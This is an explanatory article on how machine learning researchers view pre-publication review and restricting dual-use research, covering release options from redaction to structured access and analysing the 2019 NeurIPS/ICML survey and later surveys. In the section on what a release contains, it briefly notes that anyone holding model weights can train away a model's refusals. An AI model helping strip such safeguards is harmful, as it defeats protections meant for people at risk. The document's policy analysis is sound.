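# What machine learning researchers think about pre-publication review and restricting hazardous research

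## Open publication and the ways of holding research back

Machine learning researchers build programs that learn from examples, including today's chatbots, image generators and face recognition systems. Most of these researchers, at companies as well as universities, publish their findings quickly. Some of the findings could also help people commit fraud, spy on others or break into computers. Nuclear physicists, virologists and computer security researchers have argued for decades about when to withhold dangerous findings. Machine learning researchers began debating this seriously only around 2018, when they already had strong habits of openness.

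### How the field publishes

Machine learning researchers usually post a paper online as a preprint before any reviewer has checked it. Most preprints go to arXiv, a free public server. The researchers also submit the paper to a conference. Large yearly conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, fill the role that journals have in other sciences. Volunteers review each submission, and the organisers accept a fraction. This takes months, so interested readers have often had the preprint for some time before the review ends. Many researchers also post their code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and some upload the trained model.

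*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, counts all of these channels as publication. This wide definition matters because a conference that rejects a paper cannot take the preprint offline. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) cites a typical answer from mathematicians asked whether they would publish a method for breaking encryption: "I would publish it on arXiv immediately."

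The open-publication norm is the field's expectation that researchers share papers, and often code, data and trained models, freely and immediately. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof writes in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that the field's early leaders deliberately created the norm so that others could evaluate each advance and the field could move forward. Other researchers can rerun an experiment only if they have the details, and they find mistakes the authors missed. Immediate publication also lets them start on the next step the same week.

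Withholding a result can also hurt a researcher's career. Priority goes to whoever publishes first, and publication brings jobs, grants and citations, as the Partnership on AI points out. A researcher who waits a year may find that somebody else has published the result.

Some researchers have always held things back, despite the norm of open publication. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) observed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that many groups published their code but left out the settings needed to make it work well. Researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property.

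### What a release contains

Suppose a university team trains a model that can imitate anyone's voice on a live phone call after hearing ten seconds of their speech. The model could give people who have lost their speech to illness something like their old voice. It could also let a thief call a pensioner in the voice of a grandchild. Research that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes is called dual-use research. The team has several things it could share or withhold separately, and some would help the thief more than others.

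| Part | In the voice case | What it gives a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Ten seconds of speech might be enough | A direction to try, of use mainly to skilled people |
| Results | How often the imitation fooled listeners | Confidence that the effort would pay off |
| Detailed method | The model's design and training steps | A recipe, for someone able to write the code and pay for the training |
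| Code | The programs that train and run the model | Months of engineering saved |
| Data | The recordings the model learned from | The means to retrain the model or build a variant |
| Model weights | The numbers the model learned in training | The working capability, with no training bill |

Weights deserve the most attention because anyone who has them can run and alter the model. If the team had trained the model to refuse to produce politicians' voices, a user with the weights could remove that refusal with further training.

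The people who gain most also differ from row to row. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. A strong scientific insight helps experts who were already close to the result. Code matters more to less skilled people, because an expert could rebuild it from the paper, and weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model.

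Hagendorff puts one more item at the top of a similar scale, a ready-made product that takes no skill to use. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that an easy user interface puts a model within reach of malicious people with poor computer skills, whether or not the weights are public. Weights are also hard to use without code to run them, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the risks and benefits of a release depend on exactly which components are released together.

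### The ladder of restriction

The voice team could put everything online at once. Speech therapists and fraudsters could both start building on it that afternoon, and nobody could recall the files.

The next most restrictive option is redaction, which means publishing with a piece cut out. The team might describe the model and its test results but omit the trick that makes ten seconds enough. According to Hagendorff, the creators of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published an outline of the algorithm but withheld the code to protect the poker community and online poker companies. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, reports its measurements in full but omits the templates for generating the manipulative content. Its authors reason that would-be manipulators can already buy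 the know-how, whereas defenders need the measurements.

Redaction can also fail badly. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could not generate any text unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the full chatbot.

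Delaying publication is simpler, but it improves safety only if someone uses the time to fix the problem. The team could finish the paper and hold it for six months while banks that accept a customer's voice as a password switch to something else. Computer security researchers routinely do this. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes flaws in the software people use to open shared models. The researchers told the software's maintainers about the flaws and withheld any details that could enable an attack until the two sides had agreed on a timetable.

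In a staged release, developers first publish a small, weaker version of a model, study how people use it, and publish stronger versions later. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. The method depends on keeping the stronger versions private until their release. Solaiman (2023) recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, and that the weights leaked after 12 days.

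Structured access means letting people use a model or data through a controlled service or after vetting, without giving them copies. The voice team would keep the weights on its own servers. Users would log in, type a sentence and get audio back, and the service would accept a voice only with the speaker's consent. Shevlane, who set out the idea at length, separates controls on use (who may do what with the system) from controls that stop users modifying or reproducing it, and argues that the first kind is of little use without the second. The main advantage is that the team can later close an account or switch off a feature, which it couldn't do if people had downloaded the model. But outside scientists can study the model only as far as the service allows.

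Some proposals fall between offering a model only through a controlled service and letting anyone download it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests giving copies of the riskier models only to researchers with verified credentials. It says licence terms offer little protection, citing allegations that military users used Meta's downloadable models although the licence forbade it. Solaiman doubts that vetting would keep downloaded models among approved researchers, since researchers share files with one another, but thinks it still does some good.

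The most restrictive option is for the team to publish nothing. It might warn the phone companies privately, or tell nobody. The team then gets no credit, and nobody can check whether the model works.

These options are only roughly ordered by how restrictive they are. Delayed and staged release both end with everything public, while structured access may never reach that point. But for the first few months, a delay withholds more than structured access through a controlled service does.

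### Review and what can come out of it

Pre-publication review is a serious discussion, before research is published, of the harm that publishing it could do. It can end in withholding part or all of the work, or in releasing it in full.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and appeared a year later, contained an early proposal for pre-publication review. Brundage, Avin and colleagues tentatively suggested "pre-publication risk assessment" in technical areas of special concern, to work out what would happen if a capability became widely available and then decide whether and how fully to publish. They asked whether such measures might be premature, stressed the benefits of openness, and warned against using safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy. They also left open what sorts of assessment AI researchers would be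 willing to consider, a question on which nobody had good evidence at the time.

Hagendorff uses the term "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. In Hagendorff's scheme of the possible routes, a finding can go straight out as a preprint, through ordinary peer review, or through a risk assessment. Only the risk assessment has several possible outcomes, which are no publication, staged publication, distribution to selected recipients, and full publication. The weak point in this scheme is that an author who dislikes the risk assessment can post a preprint instead.

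The Partnership on AI wanted conferences to have two procedures. Ordinary reviewers would judge whether authors had thought properly about consequences, and a different, multidisciplinary group would decide how to handle the few papers that looked dangerous. More recently, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes radical openness by default but allows exceptions. Authors who withhold something would have to list it, justify withholding it, explain how others can get access, and state the condition for revisiting the decision.

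A researcher can consistently favour review and oppose nearly every restriction that might follow from it, so treating support for review as support for withholding research overstates how much restriction researchers want. Hagendorff cites polling from 2011, not specific to machine learning, in which most researchers disagreed that editors should reject a paper because reviewers worried about its social acceptability.

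### Does publishing help attackers or defenders?

Supporters of restriction argue that publication helps people who mean harm. Opponents reply that it also helps everyone else, and that defenders cannot prepare for an attack they have never heard of. Both are right, and Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to work out which effect is larger in a given case.

They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers can use it. Both questions also apply to defenders, but defenders need more than knowledge. Someone has to work on a remedy, an effective remedy has to exist, and it has to reach the people at risk at an acceptable cost.

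Publishing a software flaw after warning the vendor makes sense because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix closes the hole completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. The case for publishing is weaker when a flaw is hard to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. There was no simple remedy short of giving up master-key systems, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The case is weaker still for uranium enrichment, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

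Shevlane and Dafoe think a good deal of AI research resembles the locks more than the software. In their example, which is close to the invented one, criminals used synthetic speech to pose as a chief executive on the phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no programmer can patch. Automatic detection is of limited help, because a detector for fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and attackers can use a public detector to screen their own fakes and keep the ones that pass. Large technology companies, often the main defenders, also employ enough researchers to make many of the discoveries themselves, so they learn less from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing harms security more than it helps in "a significant fraction of cases".

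That argument rests on examples the authors chose, and they don't put a number on the fraction. It also covers only deliberate misuse. The authors leave out economic growth, scientific progress and every other benefit of openness, and say their framework should be one input among several. Someone could accept the whole argument and still publish the voice model to help patients.

The most common objection to holding research back is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set this aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to take. Hagendorff adds that others might not publish, and that restraint spreads by example. These answers are only half convincing because they depend on the field acting together. If it cannot, a careful team gives up the credit and the harm still arrives a few months later, though that delay can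 be useful if a defence is being developed.

Another objection is that anything short of full release concentrates power in whoever holds the withheld work, which for the most capable models is usually a large company. Some participants at the 2017 workshop thought this concentration was the biggest threat from AI. The Partnership on AI also concedes that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding code for safety or to protect a product.

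Some researchers have moved towards restriction even though the worry remains. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) grant that limiting access concentrates power, but argue that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for certain risks, especially biological ones. They work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells access to its models. Participants in a workshop on modelling AI risks, summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), also favoured sharing general insights widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted bodies.

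It is harder to establish what researchers in general think, and some kinds of evidence deserve more trust than others. Surveys reach people who never speak up in public, but respondents give up nothing by ticking a box, and their answers can depend on how they understood a word like "review". Open letters and other public arguments show people's reasons and how strongly they feel, but those who choose to take part may be unusual. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to write about the broader impact of their work, which drew statements from thousands who would never have volunteered one. Those authors also wanted their papers accepted, however, and the Partnership on AI warned that fear of rejection could tempt people to play risks down. Conduct is the hardest evidence to fake, because researchers give something up when they withhold a result. But it often reflects an employer's decision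 more than a researcher's opinion, and an unpublished paper may leave no trace to count.

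## The 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors

The main evidence on what machine learning researchers think about pre-publication review is a single question in a survey from autumn 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that 59% of the researchers who answered the question were in favour. The question described a fairly mild kind of review, which a third of respondents still opposed. Respondents also wanted most parts of research to be public, a view that is mostly compatible with support for review.

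### Who took part

The survey's six authors worked at Cornell University, the University of Pennsylvania and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, which studies AI policy. They emailed 3,030 researchers. Most had published at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS or ICML, and the rest had published there in 2015 and answered an earlier survey in 2016. The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, and respondents took a median of 17 minutes to complete it. A lottery gave one respondent in ten a $250 gift card. A small part of the questionnaire was about publication. It also covered trust in companies and governments, military work, emigration plans and forecasts of AI progress.

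Of the people invited, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Zhang and colleagues note that this response rate is higher than in the other surveys of AI researchers they reviewed, but five out of six people invited did not reply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which analyses the forecasts from the same survey, gives the rate as 20%, dividing 524 by the 2,652 authors from 2018 and counting the older group separately. It isn't clear which count is right, but the difference matters little here. The paper also reports that, because of a technical error, part of the sample received a version with some questions missing, and the team sent out a corrected version in March 2020.

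Respondents lived in 27 countries, mostly in North America and Western Europe. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), which used the survey's emigration questions, counted 209 respondents in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom and 21 in China, with no country recorded for another 72. The survey therefore offers very little evidence about researchers working in China.

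To check whether respondents differed from non-respondents, Zhang and colleagues collected public information on all respondents and a random sample of 446 non-respondents. Respondents were more junior. A third were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents, and their average h-index was 14, compared with 20. (An h-index of 14 means having 14 papers with at least 14 citations each.) Respondents were also more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%). About nine tenths of each group were men. When the team put all these characteristics into one regression, a low h-index and an academic job still predicted replying, but being a student did not. They concluded that there were no "concerning levels of response bias".

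Respondents can be compared with non-respondents on age and workplace, but not on opinions. People who care about the ethics of AI are probably more willing to spend 17 minutes on a survey about it. If they are also more likely to support pre-publication review, the survey overstates support for review.

### What respondents were judging

Before answering, respondents read a definition of pre-publication review. It applied to work with "some chance of adverse impacts". For such work, an institution would have a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethical implications of publication, and the discussion had to be:

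- informed, meaning that the lead and senior authors take part
- substantive, meaning that it lasts at least an hour
- serious, meaning that it can lead to real decisions, such as not publishing parts of the research.

Respondents said how much they agreed that machine learning research institutions, including firms, governments and universities, should practise pre-publication review. Zhang and colleagues asked them to consider the burdens of doing so, such as the time it would take researchers.

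This definition is easy to meet. In the invented example of the university team with the voice model, the doctoral student who led the work and the professor who supervised it could talk for an hour, decide that the benefit to patients outweighs the risk of fraud, and post everything the same evening. That would meet the definition if their university expects such talks as a matter of course and this one could really have ended with the weights staying private. The definition does not require an outside participant, a veto or a written record. The Partnership on AI's proposal for a separate group to decide on dangerous papers goes much further, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask about anything like it.

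The definition is demanding in one respect, because a great deal of machine learning research has *some* chance of adverse impacts. Taken literally, it calls for an hour's meeting for a large share of all papers, and respondents had just read a reminder about researchers' time. Some of the people who disagreed may have objected to the meetings without having a strong view on withholding research. The phrase "ethical implications" is broad enough to cover both a thief using the voice model and a hiring program that treats women unfairly, and delaying publication would do little good in the second case. Both agreement and disagreement therefore reflect a mix of opinions.

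### The answers

| Answer | People | Share of all 373 | Share of the 349 with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 76 | 20% | 22% |
| Somewhat agree | 147 | 39% | 42% |
| Somewhat disagree | 72 | 19% | 21% |
| Strongly disagree | 54 | 14% | 15% |
| Don't know | 24 | 6% | – |

The counts add up to 373 people, well short of 524. The technical error may account for some of the gap. Some respondents may also have quit before reaching the publication questions, which come last in the printed questionnaire.

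The 223 supporters are 59.8% of the 373, which rounds to 60%. The published 59% comes from adding the rounded figures 20% and 39%. Support is 64% if the "don't know" answers are excluded.

If the 373 were a random sample, the standard error would be √(0.598 × 0.402 ÷ 373), or about 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error would be roughly twice that. Support would then lie between 55% and 65% overall, or between 59% and 69% among those with an opinion. Chance in sampling is therefore unlikely to explain the majority.

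The larger worry is that the respondents were not a random sample. Those 373 people were 12% of the researchers invited. If fewer than about 49% of the others would have agreed, supporters were a minority of the whole group. A difference of 11 points between people who answer a survey on AI ethics and people who ignore it is plausible, though there is no evidence that it existed.

Supporters were also fairly lukewarm. Two thirds of them chose "somewhat agree", while 43% of opponents chose "strongly disagree". The question had no neutral answer, so respondents with a faint leaning had to pick a side or say they didn't know. The order of the questions may also have increased support for review. Before reaching that question, respondents had rated five issues picked at random from a list that included mass surveillance and cyber attacks, given their views on two kinds of military or intelligence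 research, and read about Google employees' objections to a Pentagon contract.

The 2021 abstract nevertheless uses one phrase, "strong majority", for both those in favour of review and the 68% who wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. The wording is better in Zhang and colleagues' shorter version for a 2022 conference, which keeps "strong majority" for safety research but uses "a majority" for review.

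### Which parts of the research should be public

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Each respondent rated three of them, which the survey picked at random, on this scale:

- 5: it must be shared every time
- 4: researchers need a very strong reason not to share
- 3: researchers are encouraged to share
- 2: sharing is preferred but not paramount
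- 1: it is completely up to the researchers
- 0: it doesn't matter.

For a high-level description of the methods, 84% of respondents chose the top answer, compared with 22% for the trained model (in practice, its weights). The averages below are listed first for all respondents, then by where they took their undergraduate degree, and then by workplace.

| Part | All | Europe | North America | Asia | Academia | Industry |
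|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level methods | 4.81 | 4.86 | 4.81 | 4.78 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Results | 4.63 | 4.85 | 4.58 | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.65 |
| Detailed methods | 4.52 | 4.62 | 4.52 | 4.45 | 4.47 | 4.53 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 4.38 | 4.39 | 4.25 | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| Code | 3.74 | 3.94 | 3.40 | 3.92 | 3.77 | 3.61 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 3.67 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 3.29 | 3.16 | 4.04 | 3.54 | 3.05 |

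Respondents thought researchers should almost always publish descriptions and results, which readers need to understand the research. They thought researchers should be encouraged to publish the code, data and models needed to rerun it, but most did not say this should be compulsory.

Respondents were least insistent on sharing the weights, which would most help someone trying to steal a voice, so the order suits people who worry about misuse. But the sharing question did not mention harm, and respondents could have had reasons unrelated to danger for leaving sharing optional. A company researcher might give trained models a low score because they are the company's product. An academic might do so because a paper can be good science without them. Either might hesitate to share training data that contains people's private information.

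The scale also lacks an answer for respondents who thought researchers should hold something back. Its lowest answers express indifference, so a respondent who thought it reckless to publish the weights of a voice imitator had no way to say so. The averages therefore show how strongly people felt a duty to share, but not how many thought sharing was sometimes wrong.

Most of the differences between groups are too uncertain to rely on. Each regional average is based on 33 to 57 people, and each industry average on 42 to 51. Industry researchers were half a point less insistent than academics about trained models, but the margin of error on that gap is almost as large as the gap itself, and one such result among seven items could easily occur by chance. Some people also worked in both sectors and are counted in both groups. Zhang and colleagues report no significant differences between academia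 and industry, which seems right, although a sample this small could have missed a real difference over trained models.

The comparison between countries is even weaker. Only 18 people with Chinese undergraduate degrees rated trained models, averaging 3.67, compared with 3.25 among 30 people with American degrees. The true gap could be a full point or slightly in the other direction.

One regional gap looks more reliable. People who studied in Asia averaged 4.04 for trained models, against 3.16 for people who studied in North America. Chance would very rarely produce a gap this large (0.88, with a margin of about 0.46), even allowing for the 21 regional comparisons possible in the table. Its exact size is very uncertain because the two groups had only 45 and 34 people. The gap also doesn't describe laboratories in Asia, because 39% of all respondents had studied there but only 12% worked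 there.

### Who supports review

Respondents also answered two questions about AI safety research, which Zhang and colleagues described as work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. They rated their familiarity with it from 0 (hearing of it for the first time) to 4 (had worked on it), and how much priority it should have compared with today from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more").

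The team then ran regressions on the answers of 257 people to estimate how much support for review rises with familiarity with AI safety and with the priority people think safety should get. Both predicted support. With the two in the same model, the coefficient was 0.149 for familiarity and 0.253 for priority, on an agreement scale from −2 to 2. The table doesn't give the unit, but if the coefficients are per step on each scale, someone who had worked on AI safety would score about 0.6 higher than someone new to the idea. Someone who wanted much more priority for safety would score about 0.5 higher than someone content with the current level. These are moderate effects, since moving from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" takes 2 points.

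The regressions cannot show why. Learning about AI safety might persuade people that review is worthwhile, or people who already worry about harm might both read about safety and favor review. Either way, the finding makes the low response rate more troubling, because if safety-minded researchers were more willing to take the survey, it overstates support for review.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same analysis on openness, measured as the average of each person's three answers about sharing. Neither familiarity with safety (coefficient −0.044) nor the priority given to it (0.022) significantly predicted openness. The standard errors are small, so the survey would probably have detected a strong link. This evidence suggests that researchers who care about safety favor pre-publication review more than their colleagues do, but don't want noticeably less published overall.

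The average could still obscure a narrower link, for example if safety-minded researchers wanted only model weights withheld. Each person rated three of the seven parts, so more than half never rated trained models, and the other two answers would dilute the effect among those who did. A regression on the trained-model answers alone would be a better test, although with only 143 such answers it might be inconclusive.

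### Can someone want both review and openness?

A good many respondents must have wanted both. If 60% back review and 84% say that researchers must share high-level methods every time, the two groups have to overlap by at least 44% of respondents. (Only 172 people rated high-level methods, but the survey picked them at random, so the 84% should hold roughly for the rest.)

These views are compatible as long as the review can hold back some parts of the research and not others. The voice team could publish its idea and test results but keep the weights on its own server, which would satisfy someone who insists on sharing high-level methods and also believes in serious review. The definition allows for this, since its example of a serious outcome is a decision not to publish parts of the research. Most respondents' answers, if they meant "every time" literally, do rule out a review that ends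 with publishing nothing.

It would be contradictory to say both that researchers must always release trained models and that a review should be able to stop a release. At most 22% of respondents held both views, and possibly none did, because the 40% who did not back review could include everyone who insisted on releasing models.

Even some of that 22% may have held consistent views. The review question was about work that might do harm, while the sharing question was about research in general. Someone thinking of an ordinary image recognition paper could reasonably answer "every time" without meaning to include a model for designing toxins. People who chose the second-highest answer were consistent, since a serious danger to the public is presumably a very strong reason not to share.

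Settling the matter would require comparing each respondent's answer on review with their answers on sharing. The published tables do not include that comparison, and outsiders cannot make it because the team did not release individual answers. The team had promised respondents privacy, and the field is small enough that a reader might recognise people from their answers.

### An old and hypothetical question

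The answers are now seven years old, and the respondents had different expectations of AI from those common today. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, they collectively gave even odds that by 2060 machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that such machines would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run. They also gave even odds that AI would beat the human benchmark on Atari video games by 2024, and in March 2020 DeepMind published a program that did. People who thought powerful AI was decades away had less reason to fear the consequences of publishing a paper.

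OpenAI had released the second-largest version of GPT-2 in August 2019 but was still withholding the largest when the survey closed. Respondents had probably heard the argument over that decision. It may have increased support for pre-publication review among people who took the danger seriously and reduced it among people who thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Without a similar survey from before the GPT-2 announcement, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

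Respondents could also agree with the statement without committing to anything. On military research, Zhang and colleagues went further and asked people who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of these opponents, 42% said they would resign or threaten to. People may not act as they predict, but the question makes them consider what they would give up. Zhang and colleagues did not ask supporters of review a similar question. It would have been useful to ask whether they would accept a decision to hold back their own paper a week before a conference deadline, knowing that a rival group was close to the same result.

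The survey's biggest omission is whether supporters of pre-publication review want an ethics board, a conference committee or a government agency to be able to stop a paper. The answers to the trust questions are weak evidence of whom they might accept. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents gave average scores above 2 to non-governmental scientific organisations and to intergovernmental research organisations like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The Partnership on AI got 1.89. Governments scored relatively low, and researchers working in the United States gave its military 0.73. But these questions were about trust to shape the development and use of advanced AI in the public interest. A researcher could trust a scientific association to do that and still not want it to decide which papers are published.

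## Other surveys of researchers and experts

Later surveys suggest that most AI researchers feel some responsibility for how other people misuse their work. Agreement ranges from 59% to 98%, depending on who answered and what they read. But these headline figures overstate support for restricting publication. In one survey, nearly a third of respondents said they took no steps to prevent misuse, and in the largest survey, most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source.

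### Releasing systems that are easy to misuse

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) build programs that handle human language, such as translators and chatbots. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked them whether they agreed with 32 statements about their field. Of those who took a side, 59% agreed that it is unethical to create and publicly release a system that people could easily use for harm.

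The match with the 59% who backed pre-publication review in 2019 is a coincidence. Michael and colleagues left out people who felt uninformed, found the question ill-posed or preferred not to answer. Dropping the "don't know" answers from the 2019 survey as well raises its figure to 64%.

The questions also differ in substance. The NLP statement covers systems, so it doesn't apply to a paper that describes an attack without code. It is a moral judgement about the researcher, whereas the 2019 question proposed a procedure. In the hypothetical voice model case, someone could think putting the weights online is plainly unethical but see no need for a formal review, because any decent researcher would know not to do it. Someone else could want a review but find "unethical" too harsh for a team that wants to help patients. Michael and colleagues admit that the statement is vague about what "easily"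 means and how the release happens.

The survey's sample was small and partly self-selected. Respondents were recruited through Twitter, mailing lists, emails to prolific authors, and posters and stickers at a conference in Dublin. Of the 480 people who finished, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and the analysis covered only them. About 6,300 people met that condition, so roughly one in twenty took part. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body.

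Women, who made up a quarter of the respondents, were much more likely to agree (74%) than men (53%). If nine tenths of the respondents had been men, as in the 2019 survey, about 55% would have agreed, a majority small enough to depend a good deal on who responds.

The team also found a faint link to worries about powerful AI. One cluster of opinions that tended to go together included the views that making easily misused systems is unethical, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks) matters, and that recent work is a step towards it. The cluster accounts for only 5.5% of the variation in answers, but it resembles the 2019 finding that people who cared about AI safety were keener on review.

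Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Their average guess for the statement about easily misused systems was 57%, almost exactly right, so NLP researchers seem to know that the field is divided. They underestimated how many would agree that ethical considerations can sometimes be at odds with scientific progress, guessing 59% when 74% agreed. Several respondents commented that unethical "progress" shouldn't count as progress, so people who disagreed with this statement may still take ethics seriously.

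Fewer respondents, 41%, agreed that governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems. Michael and colleagues meant the statement to cover any regulation at all, though some respondents wondered whether general privacy law counted. Since 59% thought it unethical to release an easily misused system, at least about 18% held that view without agreeing that governments should regulate.

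In the same survey, 63% of respondents said that anonymity was valuable enough to justify restricting the circulation of papers under review. They had expected about 51% to say so. The question concerned ACL conferences, which had stricter anonymity rules than NeurIPS or ICML to stop reviewers learning who wrote a paper. The result suggests that most respondents in at least one part of machine learning would accept restrictions on preprints for the sake of fair reviewing, but it doesn't show that they would accept longer or permanent limits for the sake of safety.

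### Experts on the leading laboratories

The highest figure for support comes from a survey of a much narrower group, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023). In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts to judge 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The term covered organisations that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research. Of the 51 people who replied, 25 worked at such labs, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

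Of the 51 experts, 50 (98%) agreed with the statement "Before publishing research, AGI labs should conduct an internal review to assess potential harms." Of those, 38 strongly agreed and 12 somewhat agreed, while the remaining expert strongly disagreed.

Non-response could not have reversed this result among the experts the team chose. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, supporters would still have been 54% of those invited. Non-response could have reversed the result of the 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, because its 223 supporters were only 7% of the people invited.

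The team chose people for their record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledges a probable bias towards experts it already knew. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named, including Toby Shevlane, Allan Dafoe, Irene Solaiman and Shahar Avin, all of whom had written about when to hold AI research back. Dafoe had also worked on the 2019 survey. Such respondents were likely to agree that laboratories should think about harm before publishing. Their opinion is well informed, but it is weak evidence of what the average author of a NeurIPS paper thinks.

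An anonymous evaluator made the same complaint about safety-minded respondents in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), written for The Unjournal, a group that commissions public reviews of research. The evaluator also warned against treating abstract agreement as a sign of what would happen in practice.

The second criticism seems to me the more damaging one for the 98% figure, 

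because the experts agreed with nearly everything. On average, 85% endorsed each of the 50 statements, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Half of the respondents finished within 11 minutes, which leaves about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, and call this "a feature, not a bug", since details can come later. They also took some of the statements from what laboratories were already doing or had announced, so some employees were endorsing their own employers' policies.

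The review statement is especially easy to accept because it names no consequence. A laboratory could review every paper, publish every paper, and comply in full. Statements that described a real restriction drew more dissent:

| What laboratories should do | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Review research internally for harm before publishing | 98% | 2% |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 92% | 4% |
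| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 84% | 14% |
| Strongly consider offering powerful models only through a controlled service | 76% | 8% |

Support for restriction is still high in the last three rows. Of the 51 experts, 43 agreed with the open-sourcing statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model. But these three statements are about models, and the experts might have been less willing to restrict papers.

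### What language researchers do about misuse

In *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues report an anonymous survey of people working in NLP, run from April to June 2022. They advertised it on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. They defined dual use as the possibility that someone intentionally uses a piece of work for a harmful purpose other than its main one. Only 56% of respondents agreed with that definition, and many found it too vague.

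Most respondents (77%) called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% said they thought about it often or always. Asked what they did to prevent misuse of their work, 32% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer, and 23% said they chose tasks they believed were hard to misuse. Some wrote ethics statements, described the limits of their work, or restricted access to what they had made.

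Respondents rated the tasks they worked on for vulnerability to misuse on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 2.7 for searching and mining text to 4.3 for NLP applications. Doing nothing about misuse can be reasonable for a researcher who improves a search index, who may have little to prevent. Others may do nothing because they don't know where to turn, since only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

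These percentages come from a small sample. Only 48 of the 256 participants completed the survey, and most of the rest stopped after the opening questions about themselves. Nearly all worked in Europe or North America. Kaffee and colleagues expect that people interested in misuse were more likely to finish, though one respondent who finished wrote "Please don't ruin science." If they are right, the 77% is probably too high for NLP researchers in general, and the 32% who take no steps is probably too low.

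Respondents who considered misuse mostly did so when choosing a project and when writing it up, and less often after submitting the paper. Kaffee and colleagues think this is partly a mistake, because harms are often easier to see once the model or dataset exists. They propose a checklist of eight questions for authors, covering surveillance, military use, oppression and manipulation. The last question is whether an institutional ethics board reviewed the work for dual use and approved it. Board approval is a stricter standard than the hour's discussion in the 2019 definition, but none of the questions covers whether the authors withheld anything.

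Respondents to a smaller survey proposed very different remedies. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports the results of the survey, which the ACL's executive board requested. In October 2024, van Miltenburg questioned members of SIGGEN, the ACL's interest group for researchers who build text-generating systems. The group's mailing list has between 400 and 500 members, and 23 replied. They answered mostly in their own words, so the survey shows a range of opinions but can't be used to estimate how common each one is.

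Asked how to reduce harm, some respondents wanted authors to submit research proposals to ethics boards. Others wanted researchers to open-source as much as possible, so that outsiders could examine the work critically. A board could approve a project and require full disclosure, so the two ideas are compatible, but ethics review relies on a few reviewers to spot problems early, while open-sourcing relies on many outsiders to spot them later. Nobody in van Miltenburg's summary proposed withholding papers or model weights, although respondents suggested safeguards that would make models refuse certain tasks.

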